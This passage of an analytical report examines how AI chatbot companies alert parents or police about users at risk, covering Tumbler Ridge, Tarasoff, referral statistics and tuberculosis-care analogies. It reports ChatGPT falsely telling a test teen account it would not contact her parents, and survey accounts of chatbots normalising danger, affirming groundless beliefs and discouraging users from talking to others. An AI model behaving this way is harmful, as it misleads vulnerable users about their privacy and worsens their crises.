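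OpenAI's alerts are much less intrusive than these apps. Parents can't read their teenager's conversations, and most will never get an alert. A teenager who understands this may mind the alerts no more than a smoke detector in her bedroom. She is more likely to feel invaded if she first learns about them when one brings her frightened mother to her door.

Stattin and Kerr's result is also less relevant to a crisis than to ordinary life. Parents may learn about parties and homework from what children volunteer, but many children would be much less likely to mention suicidal thoughts. An alert could reveal those thoughts, but parents would still depend on what the child tells them for everything else, including what is wrong, how long it has lasted and whether the danger has passed.

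ChatGPT can also encourage teenagers to tell a trusted adult themselves. In Common Sense Media's tests, the share of crisis replies that involved a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94% after ChatGPT for Teens launched, but the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%.

### Confiding without being a burden

Varadarajan and colleagues studied why people with serious mental health problems turn to chatbots. They used software to search 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities and found about 2,000 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They read 230 posts closely to draw up a list of reasons and experiences. They then surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in that time, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

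The most common reason for choosing AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%). Fewer participants selected being unable to afford professional help (31%) or to get it soon enough (29%). When participants named their single most important reason, 49% gave one that involved other people, such as fear of being a burden or of being judged. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, which means many had someone but did not want to burden that person.

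About one in five were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant explained that if they were admitted to hospital, nobody would be available to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

Three-quarters of participants often found their chatbot conversations helpful. But 54% reported at least one kind of harmful chatbot behaviour, such as treating something dangerous as normal, supporting a groundless belief or discouraging them from talking to other people. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits to the others but more harm. Some users, including some who are satisfied with the chatbot, therefore need other people to know what is going on.

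Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. The favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show crisis resources. Participants were divided over connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. The researchers combined the rankings into a score, with positive numbers showing a preference for crisis resources or human help over more conversation. The score was 1.30 among people without recent suicidal thoughts, 0.54 among those with them, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The people most likely to set off an alert therefore had almost no overall preference between being referred to help and continuing to talk.

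Alerts take away much of the benefit for people who confide in a chatbot to avoid worrying their family. A woman who tells a chatbot about her despair to spare her mother has no reason to do so if her mother will get a text message. OpenAI's system for adults lets her choose not to name a contact. That protects her willingness to talk, but it also means that the people most afraid of worrying others may be the least likely to sign up.

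A teenager has less say, particularly if her parents make linking a condition of having a phone. She can still try to avoid an alert by describing her feelings as a friend's, using another chatbot or writing nothing, but she may not know that she needs to. On one linked test account, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. The Durham teacher who promised a student confidentiality did not know that Gaggle was monitoring the assignment, whereas OpenAI runs both the chatbot and the alerts. A teenager who believes such a promise may disclose more. If an alert then reaches her parents, she has good reason to stop confiding in chatbots, and perhaps in her parents too.

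Other people might be relieved by an alert. The student in Highline who wrote messages for Gaggle to pass on wanted an adult to know. Participants in the 2026 survey also rated it important that a chatbot detect a crisis, and rated openness about the limits of privacy slightly higher.

The survey recorded adults' preferences, so it doesn't show what people stop typing once they know someone else may be told. A company could measure this directly by turning alerts on for a randomly chosen group of linked families a few months before the others, then comparing how often teenagers in each group mentioned suicidal thoughts. Fewer mentions would be hard to interpret, though, because teenagers might have moved these conversations to another chatbot, where the company couldn't see them.

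## Chatbot conversations reported to the police

OpenAI's alerts to parents and trusted contacts mostly concern users who may hurt themselves. If a user seems likely to hurt someone else, the company may tell the police. In a police referral, a company chooses to give the police information about a user without a legal demand. Unlike with a trusted contact, users can't choose who receives the information, and the referral may lead to their arrest. But the person it protects may be a stranger who doesn't know about the danger.

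### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged conversations about gun violence on the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. It later said the case had not met its criteria for telling them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police* (2026).

Police say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother dead at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, before killing herself.

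Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks later and came away disappointed. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* that the company would report the same account if it found it today. In March, Solomon asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should see it, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. In a letter dated 23 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was genuine.

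Victims' families sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the shooting, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). On 21 September, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. The province wants damages to help pay for the recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

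OpenAI admits that it flagged and banned the account and did not call the police. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The province bases this claim on what OpenAI whistleblowers told The Wall Street Journal. It also alleges that the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Altman conceded neither allegation when he apologised for not calling the police.

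The province also asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the tragedy, Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The police would have had almost eight months to visit the family, ask about guns and involve a doctor. But they might also have found a teenager who said she had been joking, and had no grounds to act. It would help to know how alarming the messages were, but OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations, British Columbia's attorney general told Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

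### What OpenAI reports now

Before the shooting, OpenAI's stated rule let reviewers refer a conversation to the police if it revealed "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes this wording and notes that the company handled suicidal conversations separately, by offering crisis resources.

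In its letter to Solomon, OpenAI wrote that it had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be about to commit an attack without ever discussing its target, means and timing with ChatGPT. The change is sensible, because a man who has already chosen a victim and bought a gun has no need to tell a chatbot about either. He may write every night, but only about how much he hates his former colleagues. A reviewer who waits for him to name a person, a weapon and a date may report him too late.

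Details such as a target or date help a reviewer tell whether someone has a plan or is only expressing a feeling. Many people hate their former colleagues, and some write about it at length. Without a stated target or date, reviewers have to rely more on their impression of the person, which comes entirely from text. OpenAI says mental health and behavioural experts now help with the difficult cases.

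The rule still requires the risk to be "imminent and credible". The Tumbler Ridge attack came almost eight months after the account was banned in June 2025, so it was not imminent at that point in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would refer that account today, it must either be reading "imminent" loosely or know something about the messages that the public does not. OpenAI says its investigators assess risk using "structured criteria", but its public statement does not list them.

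OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company left out details including which countries' police received the referrals, how many led to arrests and whether the number was rising.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals work. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom police accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested in June, so his case cannot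 be one of the 200.

If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer's lawyer says his client is innocent and complains that OpenAI gave investigators what the farmer typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show that he and ChatGPT were making up a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, of which 28 were emergency requests. So the company now volunteers information about possible violence far more often than governments make emergency requests for data.

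OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing how many referrals are mistaken, and it may not know, because the police are not required to tell it.

### Two reports from Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from news coverage. In one, on a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned him, and at nine the following Tuesday morning it reported him to the San Francisco police. He told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September police had not arrested him.

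In the second case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge for making a written threat.

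According to the sheriff, the user told investigators that she used Claude like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, adds that she apparently didn't know that Anthropic's employees could read her conversations. This makes it harder to describe what she wrote as a threat, because people normally make threats by telling the target, or someone who might tell the target, what they will do. She could still have been dangerous, since people can write real plans in diaries.

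Florida's statute covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state must prove a speaker at least recklessly disregarded the risk that others would find the words threatening. A defendant who believed that only software would read her messages could argue that she did not foresee this risk. If prosecutors reply that Anthropic's staff could always have read them, the monitoring that detected the message will also have helped make it a crime.

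Brinsa, a consultant, complains that Anthropic's policies establish what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat must be. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. OpenAI at least publishes the phrase "imminent and credible", but neither company gives users enough detail to predict what would happen if they wrote, for example, that they wanted to kill their landlord.

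### Nine hundred million users

Suppose that a chatbot has 900 million weekly users and that one in a million of them is planning serious violence. That makes 900 people. The company's software detects 90% of them, and wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand. Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation. They correctly pass on 90% of the dangerous users and mistakenly pass on 1% of the harmless ones. (Apart from the number of users, which is about right for ChatGPT in early 2026, all these figures are invented.)

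| In one week | Planning violence | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 899,999,100 |
| Flagged by the software | 810 | about 900,000 |
| Reported to the police after review | 729 | about 9,000 |

The software correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users, but it still flags more than 1,100 of them for every person who is planning violence. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each conversation, the company needs about 3,750 full-time reviewers. These reviewers clear 99% of the harmless people whose conversations they read, yet they report about 12 harmless people to the police for every dangerous one. For even half the reports to be right, reviewers could wrongly report only about one in 1,200 of the harmless users they see.

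That is hard to do from a stranger's words. Some of the 900,000 will be writing thrillers, and others will be furious with an ex-husband, testing the chatbot or quoting a song. Those whose messages most resemble a killer's will be the hardest to clear.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months, or about 16 a week, which is much lower than the figure in the example. Far fewer than one user in a million may be planning violence, most of those who are may not mention it to ChatGPT, or OpenAI may report only the most blatant cases and miss many others. We can't tell which from a count of referrals.

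The low figure should reassure most users. Even if every referral were a mistake, the average user would have about a one in a million chance of being wrongly reported in a given year. The chance that a stranger at the company will read something private is probably much higher, since reviewers have to read many conversations to find the few they report.

### The therapist's duty to warn

Psychotherapists have faced this problem for half a century. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff, who was abroad for the summer. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. He didn't return to therapy. Nobody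 warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October, after she came home.

Her parents sued. American law does not ordinarily require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else, but in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates an exception. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", the majority wrote. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

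In *Tarasoff*, which people often cite as a case for calling the police, the psychologist did call them, and his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Warning Tarasoff herself might have done more, because she could have stayed away from the patient. The case should make us cautious about British Columbia's claim that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting.

One of the dissenting judges, William Clark, predicted that the new duty would increase violence. He thought that people who needed treatment would avoid it or hide their thoughts from their therapists, and that therapists would have more patients locked up to protect themselves from lawsuits.

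Many states later imposed a duty to warn, while others merely allowed therapists to break confidentiality or left the matter unclear. California narrowed its own rule in 1985, and therapists there are now liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. So California's lawmakers moved towards requiring a target, while OpenAI has moved away from it. This is partly because California was deciding when a victim's family can sue a therapist, and OpenAI was deciding when it may report a user. But a vague rule is hard for either a therapist or a reviewer to apply, because almost any angry person might turn out to be dangerous.

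### Did the duty cost lives?

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States adopted their rules at different times, so he could compare changes in homicide rates in states that made warnings mandatory with changes elsewhere. He accounted for lasting differences between states and for national trends, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%.

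Edwards's explanation is much like Clark's. If patients know that a therapist must report them, those with violent thoughts may avoid therapy or not mention the thoughts. Therapists may also avoid treating potentially violent people, because they could be sued if a patient kills somebody. As a result, fewer people get help that might have stopped them from becoming violent.

The effect seems too large for this explanation. Most killers were never likely to discuss their plans with a therapist. Suppose that people whom therapy could have reached commit one homicide in ten. To raise the total by 5%, the duty to warn would have to increase killings by that group by 50%.

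Timing is another problem. Many states adopted their rules in the 1980s and early 1990s, when killings connected with crack cocaine rose and fell sharply. Controlling for national trends can't remove the effect of a wave of violence that hit some states earlier or harder than others. If those states also happened to adopt mandatory warnings around then, researchers would wrongly attribute crack-related killings to the laws.

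Therapists may also have changed their behaviour before their own state's law changed. *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (Givelber, Bowers and Blitch, 1984), a survey of therapists in several American cities, found that many outside California already believed the ruling applied to them, so they would have learned little from a later state law. Finally, Edwards measured deaths, and we would need to know what happened in consulting rooms to be confident of the cause.

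His study is therefore only weak evidence that duty-to-warn laws cause deaths, and its 5% figure should not be applied to chatbots. Still, it is a rare attempt to measure a harm that is otherwise invisible. Although a therapist can sometimes identify a person whose murder a warning prevented, nobody can identify the patients who would have calmed down if they had dared to make an appointment.

### How a chatbot differs from a therapist

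A therapist who hears something alarming from a client can ask him about it, for example whether he has a gun or has followed someone home. She may have known him for months, and she can watch his face as he answers. ChatGPT can ask questions too, but the OpenAI reviewer who influences whether the police are called reads only the text, after the conversation.

A clinician also has more choices than OpenAI. She can see a patient again the next day, change his treatment, persuade him to leave his gun with his brother, or arrange a hospital bed. OpenAI's published measures for violence include little between banning a user and calling the police, apart from notifying a linked parent when it closes a teenager's account. OpenAI also can't easily warn a potential victim, because it may know only the person's first name.

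Therapists normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, so patients can decide what to say, but chatbot companies disclose theirs in policies that few people read. The woman in Florida apparently thought she was keeping a diary. A patient who had just signed a therapist's consent form would be much less likely to make that mistake.

Therapists have a stronger reason than chatbot companies to keep secrets. Their treatment depends on patients speaking freely, and they have a professional duty of confidentiality that most people know about. A chatbot company has promised much less, so arguably it should report more readily than a therapist would. But many people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and their reasons for wanting privacy are just as strong even though the company promised less.

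### The case for reporting and the case against

A barman who heard a customer say he had a new gun and was going to shoot people at the sheriff's office would be expected to call the police. A company that reads the same words in a chatbot conversation has the same reason to act. It may be the only one that knows, and the people in danger have not agreed to bear the risk for the sake of someone else's privacy. A false report can frighten and humiliate someone, but failing to report a real threat can lead to deaths, which are worse and cannot be undone.

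The argument for reporting is especially strong when a company has already decided to ban the user. A ban without a report warns no one, and the company can no longer see what the person would have written on that account. The user may also take the ban as one more rejection. If OpenAI's staff found the Tumbler Ridge conversations serious enough to close the account, they had some reason to think that someone nearby should know about them.

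The case against routine reporting starts with the fact that most people with violent thoughts never act on them. A man who is frightened by his thoughts of killing his ex-wife may be too ashamed to tell a friend. If he tells a chatbot, it might persuade him to give his gun to his brother and see a doctor. But if he expects a visit from the police, he will probably tell it nothing, and then nobody can calm him down or report him. Some people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey had similar fears about confiding in a professional, although the survey was about emotional distress, not violence towards others.

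This argument depends on chatbots being good at calming such people, which is unproven. British Columbia and the victims' families allege almost the opposite about ChatGPT. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might keep confirming all night that the ex-wife deserves it. The argument also applies better to people frightened by their own thoughts than to someone coolly choosing a weapon, who isn't looking for help. If he stops talking to the chatbot, the only loss is the chance to catch him.

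OpenAI's latest changes weaken the argument in practice. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced on 30 October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account. Ending long conversations could help if they worsen a fixation. But the frightened man would lose access to the chatbot that was supposed to calm him down, and he could open another company's chatbot within a minute.

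A determined attacker could do the same, or run a freely downloadable model on his own computer, where no company can read what he writes. Reporting will therefore mainly catch people who are careless, impulsive or unaware that anyone is reading. Some of them are dangerous, and the woman in Florida may have been one. But as more people learn about referrals, careful attackers will leave first, and a growing share of the remaining alarms will come from people who meant no harm.

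How many people stay silent will depend on what they believe about reporting, which may have little to do with the real number of referrals. OpenAI reports about 16 users a week to the police, but one headline about a diary and an arrest can reach millions. Someone who has only read the headline can't know that his angry paragraph about his boss is very unlikely to interest the police. Publishing the criteria for referral, with examples, would reassure him. It would also show attackers what to avoid writing, though they can already guess that announcing a shooting would get them reported.

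On balance, companies should report explicit and credible plans to kill people. Few harmless users write such plans, so a narrow rule would silence few of them, and the possible benefit is very large. The case for reporting becomes much weaker as the rule expands to cover users' moods, because reviewers misjudge moods more often and the users affected include many of the people who most need somebody to talk to.

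### Laws and lawsuits

US federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Federal law has no similar requirement for threats of violence. The law on stored communications allows a provider to give the authorities the contents of messages if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, though courts have not settled how far this law covers chatbots. OpenAI (2026) uses much the same emergency test in its policy on government requests. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but does not require them to report users who threaten others.

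The shooting led to immediate pressure in Canada for a new law. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers in February to bring chatbots under the country's planned online harms legislation. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

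A legal duty to report would better protect victims when a company would rather not report a threat because of the publicity. It could also produce many reports about harmless users, such as novelists, because companies would fear a penalty for missing a killer but none for a mistaken report. Tennessee's law on school threats had a similar result in the case of a 13-year-old who made a joke.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could create something like a duty without a new statute. To hold OpenAI liable for its silence, a court would probably have to find that the company owed something to people who had never used ChatGPT, much as the California court in *Tarasoff* found that therapists owed something to people who were not their patients. OpenAI could answer that it had no patient, no treatment and no way to examine anyone. The families and the province could reply that its staff had read the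 conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban. If either case reaches the exchange of evidence, OpenAI may have to hand over the messages that its staff read in June 2025.

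## Help without surveillance and limits on reporting

Lawsuits and new laws may push AI companies to watch their users more closely and report more of them. Some tuberculosis programmes have instead tried to make staying on treatment easier by giving patients money, food or more convenient care.

### Cash and company in Peru

*A randomized controlled study of socioeconomic support to enhance tuberculosis prevention* (Wingfield, Tovar and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach in 32 shanty towns in Callao, next to Lima. The researchers invited 312 households where someone was starting tuberculosis treatment, and 282 agreed to take part. All the patients got the national programme's usual care, which included DOT at a health post. The researchers randomly chose 135 households to get extra support. These households could earn up to $230 over the course of treatment, about what earlier research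 suggested the disease would cost them out of pocket. Staff also visited them at home and ran monthly meetings where patients and their relatives could talk about living with tuberculosis.

Treatment succeeded for 64% of the patients with support and 53% of those without it.

| Result | With support (135 patients) | Usual care (147 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Cured | 71 (53%) | 55 (37%) |
| Finished treatment, cure not confirmed | 16 (12%) | 23 (16%) |
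| Stopped treatment | 22 (16%) | 26 (18%) |
| Died | 5 (4%) | 6 (4%) |
| Treatment failed | 0 | 1 (1%) |
| No result by 28 weeks | 21 (16%) | 36 (24%) |

The support made little difference to how many patients stopped treatment. Most of the gap in success rates comes from the last row, which covers patients who had moved to another clinic or were still taking their pills. Some had multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which often takes two years to treat and was more common in the usual-care group. Without those patients, the success rates are 69% with the support and 59% with usual care, so drug resistance explains only a little of the gap. Most of the others should have finished by 28 weeks unless they had interrupted their treatment, which the support may have helped patients avoid.

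The higher cure rate is less convincing, because households got a final payment if the patient was cured and relatives had completed preventive treatment. This gave supported patients a reason to ask for the test that confirms a cure. The clearest benefit was to the patients' families. Among household members under 20, 44% started preventive drugs with support, compared with 26% without it.

The cash still involved some monitoring. According to *Designing and implementing a socioeconomic intervention to enhance TB control*, it was meant to encourage screening, adherence and attendance at the social activities, and somebody had to check whether households had met the conditions for payment. But a household that did not meet them lost a payment, whereas in some pillbox programmes a patient who missed too many doses had to switch to DOT.

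### Food in Jharkhand

Many people with tuberculosis in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, are dangerously thin. In *Nutritional support for adult patients with microbiologically confirmed pulmonary tuberculosis*, Bhargava, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) followed 2,800 adult patients there. Of these patients, 82% were underweight, and the women weighed 36 kilograms on average. Each month the patients received food providing 1,200 calories and 52 grams of protein a day, along with vitamin and mineral pills. This cost 49 cents a day, including delivery.

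After six months, treatment had succeeded for 93.7% of the patients and 3.9% had died. Only 28 people, or 1%, had stopped treatment for a month or longer. These are very good results for such sick patients, but the researchers had no unfed group to compare them with, because they thought it unethical to leave starving patients without food. Patients who had gained at least 5% of their weight in the first two months had a 61% lower risk of death. Food may have saved some of them, but people who are already recovering also regain their appetite and put on weight. In four earlier randomised trials with 567 patients, the best estimate was that food cut deaths by two-thirds, though the results were also consistent with a small increase in deaths.

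The randomised part of the Indian research tested whether food prevents tuberculosis in people who live with patients. In Bhargava, Bhargava and colleagues (2023), *Nutritional supplementation to prevent tuberculosis incidence in household contacts*, families in 14 areas got rations and families in 14 others did not, while patients in all 28 areas got food. Over about two years, 96 of 5,602 relatives with rations developed tuberculosis, compared with 122 of 4,712 without them. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that rations reduced the incidence of tuberculosis by 39%. This is strong evidence that food prevents tuberculosis, but it doesn't show whether food keeps patients on their pills.

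The project also monitored its own staff. Delivery staff shared their location, families signed for the food, and supervisors phoned households at random to check that it had arrived. A clinic could monitor its response to missed doses in a similar way. Such checks might have helped the nine pillbox users who missed a dose and never heard from a health worker.

Neither the Peruvian nor the Indian research compared its support with observation. The Peruvian patients got cash on top of DOT, and the Indian patients remained under their programme's usual supervision. We therefore don't know how well cash or food would work for patients who take their pills at home unobserved. Some of the cash in Peru may have paid for patients' travel to observed doses.

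### Letting patients choose

Vo and colleagues propose a "menu" of support from which patients would choose with their doctor. WHO's *Care and support interventions for all people with TB* similarly recommends support that fits patients' needs and preferences and motivates them "without coercion". WHO dropped the name DOT to reflect its ethics guidance of 2010 and 2017, but the evidence review behind these recommendations still defined "treatment support" as any person watching the patient take medicine in real time.

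WHO found that observation had a clear advantage only among patients who also had HIV. Results were better when programmes added measures such as education, food, money or phone calls, but the combinations varied too much to tell which measures helped.

If support has to be free of coercion, a clinic can't offer DOT as one choice and then impose it on anyone who declines the others. The clinic may eventually need to insist on something if a patient might infect other people, but it should first try less intrusive means, such as offering bus fare, food or a different meeting place.

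Zambia made tuberculosis treatment more convenient during the pandemic. New guidance let patients take home two months of pills at first and another four months' supply after a check-up, with phone calls or texts in between (Tran, Moore and colleagues, 2021, *Tuberculosis treatment within differentiated service delivery models in global HIV/TB programming*). At ten clinics that adopted the system early, 1,334 of 1,449 patients (92%) completed treatment, but there was no comparison group. Nationally, the number of pills a patient took home often depended on the clinic's stock rather than the patient's wishes.

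Patients in other studies had more choice. Patients on DOT in Thailand picked their own observer, and most New Yorkers who tried both methods chose video. But none of these studies compared people who could choose with people who couldn't. The case for offering options therefore rests on respect for patients and their differing preferences, not on evidence that choice cures more of them.

### Who agrees to the monitoring

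Designers of AI systems that report on people face similar decisions, including who must agree to the monitoring and what happens after a report. Only the choice between help and penalties has much outcome data, and those data come from tuberculosis care. Advice on the other decisions is based mostly on judgement, although some chatbot experiments are relevant.

Adults should normally decide in advance whether a system may alert someone about their risk of suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes how clinicians and patients already prepare for a crisis by together writing a safety plan that lists warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. (This primer for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies, draws on talks with AI companies, clinicians and people who have been suicidal.) A chatbot could offer to help a user write such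 a plan on a calm day and ask whom, if anyone, it should alert.

The drawback is that some people will never make a plan or name a contact. More people may agree if they want what the system offers. In Peru, 90% of invited households accepted a chance to receive cash and support, and in India only 19 of the 3,141 patients researchers considered for the food project declined.

Children can't always decide alone whether to be monitored, but older children should at least know about it. A school that requires families to opt in will miss students whose parents refuse or never return the form. And a company can't require a user's consent before responding to a murder plan.

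### What the system records

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested whether people find it easier to confide in a chatbot that forgets the conversation. The 127 American participants each had two short chats, a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to some as a friendly stranger that would not remember them, and to the others as a companion that would remember and get to know them. One chat was about loneliness and relationships, and the other was about subjects like music and cooking.

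People felt more comfortable discussing loneliness with the stranger (5.98 out of 7) than with the companion (5.54). The difference was clear only when loneliness came up in the first chat. One person who told the companion little about their relationships explained, "I kept some responses vague". But the groups did not clearly differ in how honest people said they had been or in how much they wrote. When the chats began with music and cooking, people enjoyed the later talk about loneliness more with the companion than with the stranger.

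The experiment therefore shows that a promise to forget can make people more comfortable, but not that it makes them reveal more. It also changed several things at once, since the companion displayed the earlier chat and used warmer language. Neither chatbot mentioned alerting anyone, so we can't tell from the results how many people would stay silent if one did.

Cox and colleagues kept all participants' messages without reading them, including messages the chatbot had promised to forget. A company that did this with real users would be inviting them to confide under a false promise, much like the chatbot that told a test account it would not contact her parents.

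A system should keep only the information its helpers need and disclose accurately how long it keeps it. But a system without memory can't detect that someone has been getting worse for a month. Saltz and Leibowicz cite tests in which chatbots missed gradual warning signs because they treated each message separately. Deleting everything would also make it harder to find out why an alert was wrong.

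### Who receives the report

In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 Americans aged 20 to 25 to design chatbots for situations such as telling a friend about their mental health or seeing a therapist. All the participants had mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, and most had used chatbots.

One woman suggested that users could consent to share a particular conversation with their therapist. She had researched her medicine with a chatbot and then stopped taking it, partly because it spoiled her appetite. Her doctor knew she planned to do some research, but not how she had done it. A pillbox could have shown the doctor she had stopped, but the conversation might have explained why. Three other participants wanted a way to export chats for a clinician.

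Participants also wanted help telling people themselves. Some used chatbots to rehearse a difficult conversation or outline what to say. They generally wanted to put the message in their own words. A user who does this chooses whom to tell and how much to reveal, so no one needs to send an alert.

These are the opinions of a small group, and nobody has tested whether such sharing improves anyone's health. Sharing by choice will miss people who hide their worst thoughts from everyone. A friend the user has chosen may be asleep or not know what to do, so a trained crisis worker would be a useful backup.

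### What triggers a report

Even experts can't predict suicide well. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The others may still be suffering and need help. It therefore makes sense to ask someone with a high risk score how they are, but the score is a weak reason to send police to their home.

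This suggests a lower threshold for offering the user help than for telling somebody else. Crisis workers train members of the public to ask people directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, to encourage them to accept help and to tell them where to find it. When a user's meaning is unclear, a chatbot could do the same before the company considers alerting anyone else.

A higher threshold for alerts will miss people who never state a plan. Someone may write only that his family would be better off without him, then deny being suicidal when asked. His state of mind can also change within a single conversation. No trial has established where the threshold should be, and the right level depends partly on whether the alert leads to a call from a friend or to a locked ward.

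### What happens after a report

Responding with help is the best supported of these recommendations. In the trials in Peru, Kenya and Tibet, treatment results were better when patients got more practical or personal support. The trials tested packages of measures, some of which included monitoring, and did not compare help with penalties. Still, there is more evidence for support than for making people fear the consequences of a missed dose.

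Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people also avoid crisis lines because they fear the call might end with police at the door or a forced stay in hospital. They recommend considering "warm handoffs", in which the person who first hears about the problem introduces the patient directly to someone who can treat it. In a study of adolescents with depression and anxiety, patients were more likely to engage with mental health services at a children's clinic after a warm handoff than after an electronic referral. The study did not measure recovery, and the handoffs involved human staff.

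A warm handoff requires a counsellor who is available to answer. A chatbot that shows a phone number and ends the conversation may leave the user with nobody, while one that stays until a counsellor answers could at least keep him company. Warm handoffs would require companies or governments to pay for more counsellors. Support also costs money in tuberculosis care, where Wingfield and colleagues estimated that their support programme would add about 15% to Peru's budget for each patient.

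Some people will refuse every offer of help. If a man is about to shoot someone or has already taken an overdose, a person could die before he agrees to talk to a counsellor. Emergency services should remain available for such cases but should not be the usual response to a worrying remark.

### Seeing and contesting the report

People can't correct a report they never see. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested a way to let people check what they had told a chatbot before it went to someone else. The chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, a sensitive subject because some had hidden it from employers. One group sent the researchers their transcripts unchanged. A second group could edit theirs freely first, and a third could also use software that highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer wording, such as "recently" for a date.

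The group with the software removed 41% of the identifying details. The group that edited unaided increased them by about 3%, because people mostly corrected mistakes or added explanations. The answers were about equally good in all three groups, so people could protect their privacy without making their answers less useful.

A similar screen could let a student delete the fact that he is gay from an alert but keep the fact that he wants to hurt himself. This is only a suggestion, because Li and colleagues studied calm people discussing their careers. Someone in a crisis might delete the sentence that matters most, or hurt himself while the alert waits for his approval. If someone may die within hours, it would be safer to send the alert first and show it to him as soon as possible afterwards. A company might have to wait longer before telling a user that it has reported his plan to attack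 someone, since telling him could make him attack sooner.

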